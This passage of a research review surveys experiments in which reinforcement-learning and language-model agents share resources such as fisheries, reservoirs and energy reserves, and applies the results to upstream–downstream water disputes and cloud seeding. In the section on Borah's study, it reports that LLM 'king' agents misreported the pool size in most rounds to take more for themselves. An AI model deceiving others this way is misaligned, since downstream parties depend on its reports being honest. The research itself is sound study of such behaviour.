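In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents different rewards or weapons. In one version, five agents earned 1.5 for each apple and the other five earned 0.5. When all of them learned independently by Q-learning, they overharvested and fought, and the low earners used the beam more. Here the fighting did not bring the apples back. In another version, five agents had a wider beam and used it more effectively, but the group still overharvested. All the agents had equal access to the apples in both versions. Demir and colleagues suggest unequal access as a subject for future work, which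 would make the game more like a river.

The number of agents matters too. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one agent alone, then added others one at a time, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage. Groups of two to four sustained their harvests in all five runs, but harvests collapsed in groups of five to seven. With more agents, each bears a smaller share of the damage it causes.

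The cattle example from the first section works the same way. An extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of benefit and does 3 units of damage, which the herders share equally. With two herders, the owner bears 1.5 units of the damage and doesn't add the cow, but with four, the owner bears only 0.75 and adds it.

Agents can also fail to learn an action that would benefit them when the reward comes much later. Willis and colleagues tested agents in a game where eating a mushroom made more of the same kind grow. Eating a red mushroom immediately rewarded only the eater, while the reward for eating a green one was shared among all the agents. Eating green mushrooms was still the best long-run choice for a selfish agent, because the others would later eat the new green ones and it would share in those rewards. Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, but those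 that trained as the group gradually grew learned to eat green ones. An upstream system might similarly fail to learn that releasing water would later benefit its own region, for example through trade with a richer neighbour.

Even when a resource survives, agents may not share it equally. *Kant-Q* (2026) uses a simulated lake fished by five agents, based on a game for testing language-model agents. When Q-learning agents were rewarded for the group's total catch, regardless of who caught the fish, the lake survived all 12 months and the agents caught an average of 113 tons each, close to the maximum of 120. But equality was only 0.70, and 16 per cent of the agents' monthly catches overused the lake.

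### Four valves on one water supply

Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, simulated a shared supply of water instead of apples. Four agents each controlled a valve on a pipe from the same treatment plant to a different group of users, such as farms or factories. The plant started with 0.5 units of water, and each open valve drew 0.025 units per step. The researchers varied how much water the plant gained per step, from 0.1, enough to supply all four open valves, down to 0.03. An episode ended after 1,000 steps or when the water ran out.

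At the highest refill rate, all four valves could stay open indefinitely. At the lowest, leaving them open would empty the plant in about seven steps and deliver roughly 0.7 units. If the agents instead kept their valves closed about 70 per cent of the time, they could deliver about 30 units over the full 1,000 steps.

Pretorius and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms. In one, the agents learned without sharing information. In three, they shared information with their neighbours, such as what they observed or how they were likely to act. In the other three, they also learned to send messages. Each agent's reward was mostly the water it delivered, plus a tenth of its neighbours' rewards.

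As water became scarcer, the agents generally closed their valves more often. But at the lowest refill rate, when restraint mattered most, agents using three of the four algorithms without messages, including the fully independent one, closed their valves much less often and drew water too fast. Agents that sent messages generally closed their valves less than the others when water was scarce, possibly because they coordinated better and did not need to hold back as much.

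The researchers then tested mixtures of greedy and cooperative agents at a refill rate of 0.055. They called an agent greedy if it kept its valve closed less than 25 per cent of the time, and cooperative if it kept it closed more than 35 per cent of the time. Fully independent agents had two equilibria. In one, all four cooperated and delivered the most water. In the other, two were greedy and two cooperated, and the group delivered less. Neither equilibrium was stable, since a small disturbance might move the agents away from it.

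Two of the message-sending algorithms, DIAL and CommNet, had equilibria with the highest total reward for the group, but greedy agents got more than cooperative ones. Only the third, NeurComm, gave no agent a reason to be greedy, but when all its agents cooperated, they shared the water less equally than under the other two.

These results suggest that exchanging messages can help controllers share a supply when they all draw from it on the same terms. All four valves drew from one plant, so any agent that drew too much would eventually run out of water too. The results do not show that messages would lead an upstream controller to leave water for others.

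### Reservoirs in a chain

Some newer simulations do have upstream and downstream positions, but their agents work towards shared goals. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (2025), each agent controls a reservoir in a network where water generally flows from one corner to the opposite one. Each agent tries to keep its own reservoir at a good level while helping to reduce floods and droughts across the network. Predictions become less certain further downstream, and can be wrong by more than 40 per cent after ten reservoirs. A downstream region could therefore have trouble predicting its supply even if every upstream operator wanted to help.

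*MARLIN* (2025) trains reservoir agents on four goals for the whole system: flood safety, water supply, river ecology and low operating costs. *Learning Multi-Agent Reservoir Cooperative Operations Over Multi-Relational Directed Acyclic Graph* (2026) also has reservoirs cooperate, in a network where water flows only one way, but its method has not yet been tested on real reservoirs. Such systems might suit one authority that runs a whole river. Neither paper tests what happens when rival governments own the dams and give each agent a different goal.

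Two other recent studies give each party its own interests but leave out the one-way flow. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), each participant is also a local resource pool shared with its neighbours, and a learned planner divides what the pools produce. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues, 2025) models countries that learn independently how much to cut emissions and how much to spend on adapting to climate change. Each country bears its own costs, but all experience the same rise in global temperature, so a country that keeps polluting suffers some of the damage itself.

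### From apples to rivers and rain

Apples grow back only if some remain, but the water entering region A each year mostly does not depend on how much A took the year before. A could therefore take all 100 units every season without running out, so it faces no real equivalent of the collapse in the apple game.

Two of the game's four measures would also fail to show the problem. Sustainability would look good because A would collect its reward steadily, and peace would be perfect because nobody was fighting. The damage would show in the other two measures. With the benefits from the river example, equality would be 0.5, the lowest possible for two regions, compared with 0.87 at the joint optimum, and the total benefit would be 500 instead of 860.

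A collapse is more likely where overuse today reduces tomorrow's supply, as with an aquifer or the stored water in the Colorado's reservoirs. But collapse is less serious in the games than in reality, because the apples return at the start of each episode. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, built a similar world that never reset, with thousands of agents that evolved over generations. The system collapsed in three of their five runs. Software that manages an aquifer might likewise deplete it permanently while still learning.

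The recovery through conflict should not carry over to rivers. In the apple game, any agent with a beam could remove any other, but B has no way to stop A from reaching the water. Having few parties would not help either. The small groups in Willis and colleagues' study held back because each agent bore a large share of the damage it caused, but A bears none of the damage it causes, even with only two regions.

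The experiment in which only one agent had a beam is the closest match to a river. Like that agent, A can keep others from the resource, and they can't do the same to A. The inequality should therefore carry over, and it should last, because A's advantage comes from its location and B can't catch up by learning. A would probably also conserve the water in its own reservoir. That kind of care can protect a patch of apples, but on a river it can harm a neighbour that depends on what the owner releases. In the drought example, A kept 30 units while B went short.

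The benefit of messages might not carry over, because B's messages can't change which choice gives A the most reward. Giving A a tenth of B's reward, as in the valve experiment, would help only a little. In the river example, A would take about 89 units instead of 100.

Experiments with people suggest when an upstream user will hold back. John M. Anderies of Arizona State University notes that most studies of shared resources put everyone in a similar position, unlike irrigation systems. *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* describes games in which villagers in Colombia and Thailand first contributed to a shared water system and then took water in turn. Upstream players took more than an equal share but left enough for downstream players to keep contributing. Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011) found that downstream players rebelled if the upstream share was very large.

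Unlike the upstream villagers, who needed something from those downstream, A needs nothing from B. A learning system in A's position might show similar restraint if, for example, B helped pay for the dam and could stop paying. Researchers can explore such conditions with *Evolution of Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, a model in the Computational Model Library in which simulated downstream agents invest less when they get too little water.

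Cloud seeding is even less like the apple game. Seeding today does not noticeably reduce the region's own supply of clouds next month, and the neighbour's loss may be too small for a learning system to detect. MacCracken and O'Laughlin estimated that natural variation is ten times the effect of seeding. If so, a system would need about 800 seeded storms and 800 unseeded ones to detect the effect in the target area, using the common statistical standard of a difference of two standard errors. If the neighbour lost only 9 per cent of what the target gained, as in the rough estimate for Texas, the neighbour's system would need nearly 100,000 of each to detect the loss.

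## What language-model agents do in a commons

The agents in the apple games had to learn everything from rewards. An agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, starts with habits learned from an enormous amount of text, which probably includes accounts of overfishing and of Hardin's pasture. Researchers describe a situation in words, and the agent answers with the amount it will take. It can also bargain with other agents and write rules for them.

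A Q-learning agent updates its policy as it plays the game, but a language model usually doesn't. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) notes that a frozen language model can react to a falling balance in its prompt without updating its policy. Any restraint it shows must therefore come from its earlier training, its instructions or the written record of previous rounds.

### A fishery described in words

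*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation behind most later experiments. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately, and at the same time, how much to catch. The simulation then reveals every catch, and the agents discuss what to do. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months.

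A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each.

Early overfishing is a mistake even for a selfish agent. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month while the other four catch 10 each. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, so the safe catch drops to 8 tons per agent. If all five then keep to that limit, the greedy agent ends the year with 108 tons instead of 120. Taking the extra 10 tons would increase its total catch only if it did so in the last five months.

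GovSim uses the same arithmetic for two other settings. In one, shepherds share a pasture. In the other, factory owners pollute a river they all depend on, and none of them is upstream of the others.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now old. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 7 and GPT-4 Turbo 6, while most smaller models used up the resource in the first month or two. A later replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the finding that larger models do better. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to agents failing to work out how their catches would affect the stock later. Groups sustained the resource for longer when the prompt asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

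### Talk, leaders and larger groups

In GovSim, discussion reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and 62 per cent of what the agents said was negotiation. Discussion also gave some protection against a selfish newcomer. When Piatti and colleagues added one to groups of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53 to 33 per cent, but in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

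Agents can coordinate without talking if they have another way to arrive at the same division of the task. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed communication from GovSim. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so when each tries to predict the others and respond, they can all make the same mistake. Agents instructed to predict and respond in this way achieved a total gain of 207. Agents instructed to work out a division of the task from the shared situation, then take the part that matched their own role, achieved 400. This method helps only when all the agents want the resource to last.

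Elected leaders also helped, even though each agent still chose its own catch. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) modified GovSim so that candidates proposed policies, the other agents voted, and the winner's policy guided the group. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and lasted more than twice as long.

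Those averages hide large differences between leaders. These are the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, in runs of up to six rounds:

| Leadership | Average rounds survived | Runs that lasted all six rounds | Equality of catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Elected leader | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Permanent leader told to care about the group | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
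| Permanent leader told to outdo the group | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |

Groups with a good permanent leader did better than groups that held elections. Elections mainly protected groups from bad leaders, because voters usually preferred candidates who favoured the group. On a river, region A would appoint the operator of its own system, and region B would have no vote.

A basin may contain only a few countries but hundreds of irrigation districts, each of which could let an AI assistant control its pumping. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of up to 256 agents. To make groups of this size practical, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain language and turn them into code. In one game, each agent's strategy set its harvest in every round at either a restrained amount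 or twice that amount. The stock recovered fully if every agent took the smaller amount, but was gone after one round if every agent took the larger.

The instructions strongly affected how often agents held back. In a short four-player version, agents using strategies written to favour the group held back 33 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 28 per cent for strategies written to favour the agent itself.

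Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instructions had earned others more. In groups of four, the users' total was 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible to the best. In groups of 64 it was only 15 per cent, and most users had switched to selfish instructions. Under the game's rules, one greedy player in a group of four reduces the next round's stock from full to 84 per cent, a drop that player will notice, while one in a group of 64 reduces it only to 99 per cent. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of restrained players, whose success others then copy.

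### One agent that can take what is left

Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closest of these experiments to representing an upstream region, because it gave one agent far more power than the others. Its design follows a laboratory experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people.

Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Three of them, the peasants, each take up to $30 without seeing what the others take. The fourth, the king, sees how much is left and may take all of it. The remainder doubles, up to $120, and the game continues for up to 12 rounds unless less than $12 remains. In each round,

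an agent's payoff = (amount it took ÷ 3) + (amount left in the pool ÷ 4)

Borah compared this with a game among four equal agents, and with a milder version in which the last agent, the boss, could take no more than $30. In a fourth version the king also announced the size of the pool, truthfully or not, before the peasants chose. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, that lasted all 12 rounds:

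| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across these models and five others, a king reduced the survival rate by an average of 73 per cent. Of the other five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash survived every run with a king.

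Some kings took more than was in their own interest. If each peasant takes $12, $84 is left. A king who takes all of it gets a payoff of 28 and ends the game, while one who takes nothing gets 21 and the pool is full again for the next round. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what was left and ended every game in the first round. The same model correctly answered all 50 questions in a separate test of sustainable harvesting, which counts against the explanation that agents overuse a resource because they can't do the arithmetic.

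The word "king" was not to blame either. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly as before.

Kings who could misreport the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models tended to understate the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. A downstream operator that relied on an upstream system's reports of its own reservoirs would face a similar risk.

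GPT-4o's restraint is less reassuring than it looks. In the surviving runs that Borah examined in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share in the final round, as a patient but selfish player would. In Borah's comparison with people, the 19 human kings took $18.16 on average, and GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in their first round. But the people played only once, while GPT-4o had 11 later rounds to protect.

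A king also has reasons for restraint that region A lacks. He receives a quarter of whatever he leaves in the pool, and he loses his future income if he empties it. The king moves after the peasants have taken their share, whereas region A acts first.

### Too little for everyone

Agents that share a resource well in good times may stop doing so when it becomes scarce. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, measured where this happens. Four copies of a model each manage an electricity user that has a battery and spare power during the day. They can cut some of their demand, contribute to a shared reserve or draw from it at night. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use can reduce the reserve's later capacity. The agents cannot communicate.

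The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. Together, the agents need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from it per round, and the researchers varied how fast it could refill. The last three columns show how far the reserve was below half full, on average over 24 rounds:

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
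| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models began to overuse the reserve once demand exceeded its fastest refill rate. In 29 of the 30 runs in the scarcest condition, the agents nearly emptied it and then had to buy more power from the grid. They had needed to close a gap of only 1.83 kWh a round, less than 5 per cent of the 40 kWh they used each night.

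Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked that the reserve could have lasted by calculating what a planner serving the whole group would do. The planner kept the reserve healthy in every condition. Simulated selfish users also did so when they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, but at 90 per cent they drained it much as the language models had. The models therefore behaved like impatient users, though the experiment can't show whether this was because they planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate.

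In the scarcest condition, more reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent but made no clear difference to the other two models.

The reserve and the apples both refill according to how much is left, but a river does not, so overuse of water may begin at a different point. A system that shares well in simulated wet years could still fail in a drought.

Agents might avoid such failures by making their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents fishing a GovSim lake wrote laws as short computer programs. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority took effect automatically. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round (35 for the group) and starved if its catch and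 savings fell short.

Rehm used eight models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families, with five runs of each. When the lake could supply 50 units a round, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent. The gain is promising but uncertain, because chance alone would produce one that large about once in 28 trials (p = 0.035), and p rises to 0.21 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made.

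The advantage disappeared when the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units. Agents starved in all 40 groups without laws and in 39 of the 40 with laws. Expelling one agent early would have reduced demand to match the supply. Agents often proposed expulsions but nearly always voted them down when the ballot named the agent to be expelled.

A shared fund of 100 units worked better. With it, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation, and 10 of those kept all five members, because the agents passed laws to share out the fund. With extended reasoning, 11 groups also avoided starvation, but all 11 had expelled members. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, only 6 groups avoided starvation. The fund shows why a side payment can make a hard agreement easier to reach, but Rehm's agents also had a government that carried out every law, and two countries that share a river do not have one.

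### From a game in words to a dam gate

The results vary too much between games to say how a model would run a dam. With equal agents and no leader, GPT-4o sustained the resource in 8 of 15 runs of Piatti and colleagues' game, all 5 runs of Borah's, and none of the 10 runs of Faulkner and colleagues' game in which the agents were told to be truthful. All three games involved sharing a renewable stock, but they differed in the number of agents, how the stock regrew and whether the agents could talk.

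Small changes in wording also affect how agents behave. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements about how the agents regarded one another to GovSim prompts. With the rules unchanged, friendly groups of three clearly did better than hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, friendly prompts helped some models and hurt others. In one of Rehm's tests, under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after one about self-interest. A water authority's instructions would probably be closer to the sentence about self-interest, and might also describe the neighbour as an adversary.

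Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that when a prompt spells out the payoffs, models may also recognise the game and retrieve a familiar answer from their training instead of reasoning about the case. Their simulation leaves the payoffs out, so agents have to infer the effects of their actions from what happens. A dam operator would also not be given an exact rule, such as that the fish double every month.

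These experiments also don't show what the strongest current models would do. The 2026 studies mostly used small, cheap models or older ones such as GPT-4o, and more capable models have appeared since. The newest results come from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Same Method, Different Task* includes it in a 540-agent pilot that tests whether agents act differently when their solvency depends on how much they take. More capable models may not show more restraint. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o as a king, and extra reasoning helped in some experiments but not in others.

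Researchers have begun to simulate more realistic rivers. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) models farmers along the Amu Darya in Central Asia. Upstream farmers get the irrigation water first, but downstream farmers get the first chance to fish in the lake at the river's end. Heavy irrigation shrinks the lake and its fish stock, so upstream farmers who also fish there lose something by taking too much water, a loss Region A doesn't face because it has no such lake.

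A language model might never choose a dam's releases directly. *WaterAdmin* (2026) describes a design for a community's water network in which language-model agents read weather reports, event schedules and human instructions, and turn them into targets for demand, pressure and tank levels. A separate machine-learning model then sets the pumps and valves. If a dam worked this way, the second model would receive only the targets, so the language model could express concern for people downstream without changing how much water the dam releases. To find out how such a system would affect a neighbour, researchers would have to test both models together, with the region's real instructions, in a simulated drought on a river that crosses the border.

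## Measuring what an intervention costs the neighbours

Anyone who wants an AI system to count a neighbour's loss has to give it a number, and no instrument can read that number directly. The loss is the difference between two quantities:

loss to B = what B would have received without the intervention − what B received

The water that region B loses to an intervention by its upstream neighbour A is the difference between what B would have received without the intervention (the *counterfactual*) and what it did receive. A gauge at the border measures only what B received. If it shows 60 units, A may have taken 40 from a river of 100, or 10 from a river of 70. Researchers can estimate the counterfactual by deciding at random when to intervene, by running a model with and without the intervention, or by tracing and gauging the water itself.

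### Deciding by lot

Randomised seeding trials use the unseeded storms to estimate what would have fallen anyway. A trial in Oman's Hajar Mountains from 2013 to 2018 applied the same method to ionisers, which are high-voltage wires on the ground that charge particles in the air. The charge is meant to make cloud droplets merge. On each of 488 days, a random schedule fixed in advance determined which half of the ionisers to switch on.

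*Bias-Adjusted Attribution Estimation for Rainfall Enhancement Trials* (Tho, Chambers and Welsh, 2026) reanalysed readings from up to 201 rain gauges. A gauge counted as downwind if it lay in a corridor 75 km long and 30 km wide, running from an ioniser the way the wind blew that day. The trial produced 2,176 readings downwind of a working ioniser and 1,992 downwind only of idle ones.

The model treats each reading as natural rain multiplied by an enhancement factor. If a gauge collected 12 mm and the factor is 1.2, then 10 mm was natural and the ioniser added 2 mm. For the same reading, a factor of 0.8 would mean that 15 mm would have fallen naturally and the ioniser reduced it by 3 mm.

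The model works in logarithms, and converting the results back to millimetres introduces a bias. Suppose the ionisers do nothing, but the estimated logarithm of the factor is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The estimate of natural rain is then either 82 or 122 per cent of the true amount, which averages 102 per cent. Tho and colleagues corrected for this bias and found a smaller increase in rain than an earlier method had found in the same data, though both increases were statistically significant.

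The Oman trial provides little evidence about effects on anyone farther away. The analysis leaves out gauges beyond the corridors. It also keeps only readings above zero, so a place where the ionisers had stopped the rain altogether would drop out of the data. Once there were ten ionisers, five ran on every trial day, so a region far enough downwind to receive air from all ten would have had much the same exposure each day, with no untreated days for comparison.

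Randomisation also can't keep the treatment from reaching the comparison group. Suppose seeding increases precipitation by 10 mm in A and reduces it by 4 mm in B. If analysts use B as the untreated comparison, they will find a difference of 14 mm, which exaggerates A's gain and conceals B's loss. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, explain that such comparisons mix treatment and spillover effects even when the treatment is assigned at random.

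One proposed remedy is to randomise twice. For cloud seeding, researchers could first randomly choose which valleys get heavy seeding and which get none, then randomly choose which places to seed within the seeded valleys. Comparing the unseeded places in seeded valleys with places in unseeded valleys would measure the spillover, provided that nothing drifts from one valley to the next.

Researchers therefore have to decide how far an effect can reach. Park (2026), in *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*, shows how to test an assumed radius against the data. In two large anti-poverty programmes, the test supported some previously assumed radii and rejected others. Where it rejected one, the new radius gave a substantially different estimate of the programme's effect.

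### How many storms it takes

A well-designed trial can still be far too small. The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

storms per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ loss)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss that is really there, known as the trial's *power*. Suppose rainfall varies so much between storms that its standard deviation equals its mean, and that 20 suitable storms arrive each year:

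| True loss of rain | Storms needed in each group | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98 | 10 years |
| 20% | 390 | 39 years |
| 10% | 1,570 | 157 years |
| 5% | 6,300 | 630 years |

(The earlier estimate of 800 storms for an effect a tenth the size of natural variation gave only an even chance of detecting it, which is why the figure here is nearly twice as large.)

A trial with 98 storms in each group would have about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent loss. The measured difference would have to reach 28 per cent to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the effect at least fivefold. About one in six significant results would show a gain instead of a loss. This is another reason for caution about the 40 per cent loss reported in Arizona.

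A trial needs fewer storms when B's rain can be predicted more accurately. If rainfall at unaffected sites accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in B's rain, a trial to detect the 5 per cent loss needs about 1,250 storms in each group instead of 6,300. Extra gauges add less information than independent ones would, because gauges under the same storm record similar amounts. With a correlation of 0.5 between gauges, 20 of them provide about as much information as two independent ones. *Embracing Spillover* (2026) therefore lists spatial correlation among what designers need to know before choosing a sample size.

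The treatment schedule also affects what a trial can measure. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) proposes choosing treatments so that the neighbours' exposure varies as much as possible. In Oman, that might have meant switching all ten ionisers on or off together. A distant region would then have had treated and untreated days to compare, but the operators could not have compared active and inactive ionisers on the same day.

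### One storm, simulated nine ways

Simulating the same storm with and without seeding avoids the natural variation between storms, but the result depends on the model. Xue, Weeks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison between Observed and Simulated AgI Seeding Impacts in a Well-Observed Case*, tested one such model on a storm from the SNOWIE campaign in Idaho. Radar data suggested that seeding had added 64 to 157 acre-feet of water in that storm.

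Nine seeded simulations, each compared with a matching unseeded one, varied the background particles, winds, grid size and other settings. The estimated effect of seeding ranged from 65 to 331 acre-feet, or 1.4 to 9.1 per cent of the natural snowfall.

The original data had the wind blowing too much from the south, and replacing them raised the simulated snowfall without seeding by 88 per cent, from 3,467 to 6,523 acre-feet. That increase is about 25 times the seeding effect in the corrected run. Most of the error cancels out when the seeded and unseeded runs use the same wind, but the seeding effect still grew by 47 per cent, and the extra snow landed in a different part of the basin. Near a border, such an error could assign the snow to the wrong region.

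With the better wind, four high-resolution runs produced an average of 141 acre-feet, compared with the radar average of 100, and the simulated snow covered an area of almost exactly the right size. This is good evidence that the model can reproduce the effects of seeding near the target. But each radar had a range of only about 50 km, so nobody could check the model against what happened in the next state.

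Few storms have been watched so closely, and researchers can't easily tell which settings are right for the others. They can instead run an *ensemble*, a set of simulations with different plausible settings, and report the range of results. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) did this for the Wyoming trial, whose statistics had been inconclusive. AI weather models can run large ensembles with much less computing, but researchers can't use a model to work out who lost rain if rain can vanish from its simulations, as it did from GenCast's under the adversarial attack.

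### Tracers and gauges

A tracer is a substance that moves with the air or water and that researchers can identify later. Silver in B's snow shows that A's seeding material arrived, but it doesn't show that the seeding produced any of the snow, because falling snow can wash silver out of the air. Dye or salt in A's drainage water can be more useful because it shows how much of the water returns to the river and how long it takes, which is most of the information needed to calculate B's loss.

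Gauges alone are a poor way to measure the effect of seeding. In the Idaho simulations, seeding added between 0.04 and 0.18 mm of water at one site and less than 0.02 mm at two others, which is too little to distinguish from natural snowfall in the gauge record.

Rivers are easier to measure, but small gauge errors still matter. Suppose A takes 20 units, half of that drains back, and the gauge at the border reads 90. If the gauge upstream of A reads 100 but could be wrong by 5 per cent, B's loss is between 5 and 15 units. The spillover coefficient, which is B's loss divided by the amount A took, could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, even though both gauges work and A's withdrawal is recorded accurately.

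If there is no gauge above A, analysts can forecast B's flow from records made before A built its dam, then subtract the measured flow. This method needs no unaffected region for comparison, which helps when the dam has affected everyone on the river. But it assumes that the old pattern would have continued, so Celli and colleagues trust such forecasts mainly in the short term. On the Colorado, analysts who forecast from twentieth-century flows would wrongly attribute this century's drop in natural flow to upstream users.

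### The cost of a wrong coefficient

The river example shows how much such errors matter. Let B receive 100 − θx, where x is what A takes and θ is the spillover coefficient. With the same benefit formulas as before:

total benefit = 700 + (10 − 2θ)x − 0.05(1 + θ²)x²

best x = (100 − 20θ) ÷ (1 + θ²)

As in the first section, A should take 72 units if θ is really 0.5, and an optimiser that assumes θ = 0 loses 49 of the possible 1,024 by letting A take all 100. One that assumes θ = 1 lets A take only 40 and loses 64. The table gives the lost benefit for each combination:

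| True θ | Assume 0, A takes 100 | Assume 0.5, A takes 72 | Assume 1, A takes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 0 | 64 |
| 1 | 360 | 102 | 0 |

Assuming that every unit gained was taken from the neighbour can therefore lead to a worse outcome than ignoring the neighbour altogether. The worst outcome in the table, however, comes from assuming that the neighbour loses nothing when it in fact loses every unit gained.

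Suppose the two regions think θ is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The choice with the highest expected total is then about 64 units, a little less than the 72 that suits the average coefficient, because B's losses grow more than proportionally with the water it goes without. Learning the true coefficient before deciding would raise the expected total by 42. If the total is in millions of dollars, gauges and tracer studies that settled the question would be worth up to $42 million a season to the two regions together. An imperfect study would still help, since narrowing θ to between 0.25 and 0.75, as in the gauge example, reduces the largest possible loss to about 19 if the true value is 0.5.

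### Heat relief in California, hotter summers in Europe

When an intervention changes the climate, the affected neighbour may be far away and the coefficient may change, unlike in the examples so far. *Marine cloud brightening* is a proposal to spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean, giving them more and smaller droplets that reflect more sunlight. In *Diminished efficacy of regional marine cloud brightening in a warmer world* (2024), Jessica Wan and colleagues simulated its use over the North Pacific to relieve summer heat in the western United States.

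In today's climate, brightening a stretch of ocean near the Aleutian Islands reduced the western United States' risk of dangerous heat exposure by 55 per cent. Brightening a much closer area, off California, reduced it by only 16 per cent. Under the warming expected by mid-century, the same interventions barely helped the region or made its heat worse. Heat stress also rose elsewhere, including in northeastern Asia, Europe and the central United States, according to the science magazine Eos.

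Wan and colleagues suspect that the cause is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. It responded differently to the brightening in a warmer world. If they are right, monitoring stations around the target would miss the damage, and a coefficient measured in 2026 could have the wrong sign by 2050. But they used a single global model with idealised assumptions, as co-author Simone Tilmes pointed out in UCAR's *Artificial climate control might become ineffective* (2024). Haruki Hirasawa, a climate scientist who was not involved, told Eos that simulated responses of the Atlantic circulation vary, and cautioned against generalising.

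Later work suggests that the effect on other regions depends largely on where clouds are brightened. *Subtropical Marine Cloud Brightening Suppresses the El Niño–Southern Oscillation* (2025) found that brightening clouds over the subtropical eastern Pacific would weaken the swing between warm El Niño and cool La Niña conditions, by about 61 per cent according to UC Santa Barbara. That swing affects weather far beyond the Pacific. SilverLining's *Could Brighter Clouds Provide Regional Cooling?* reports on a comparison of several models in which brightening only Arctic clouds did no significant harm to temperature or rainfall elsewhere.

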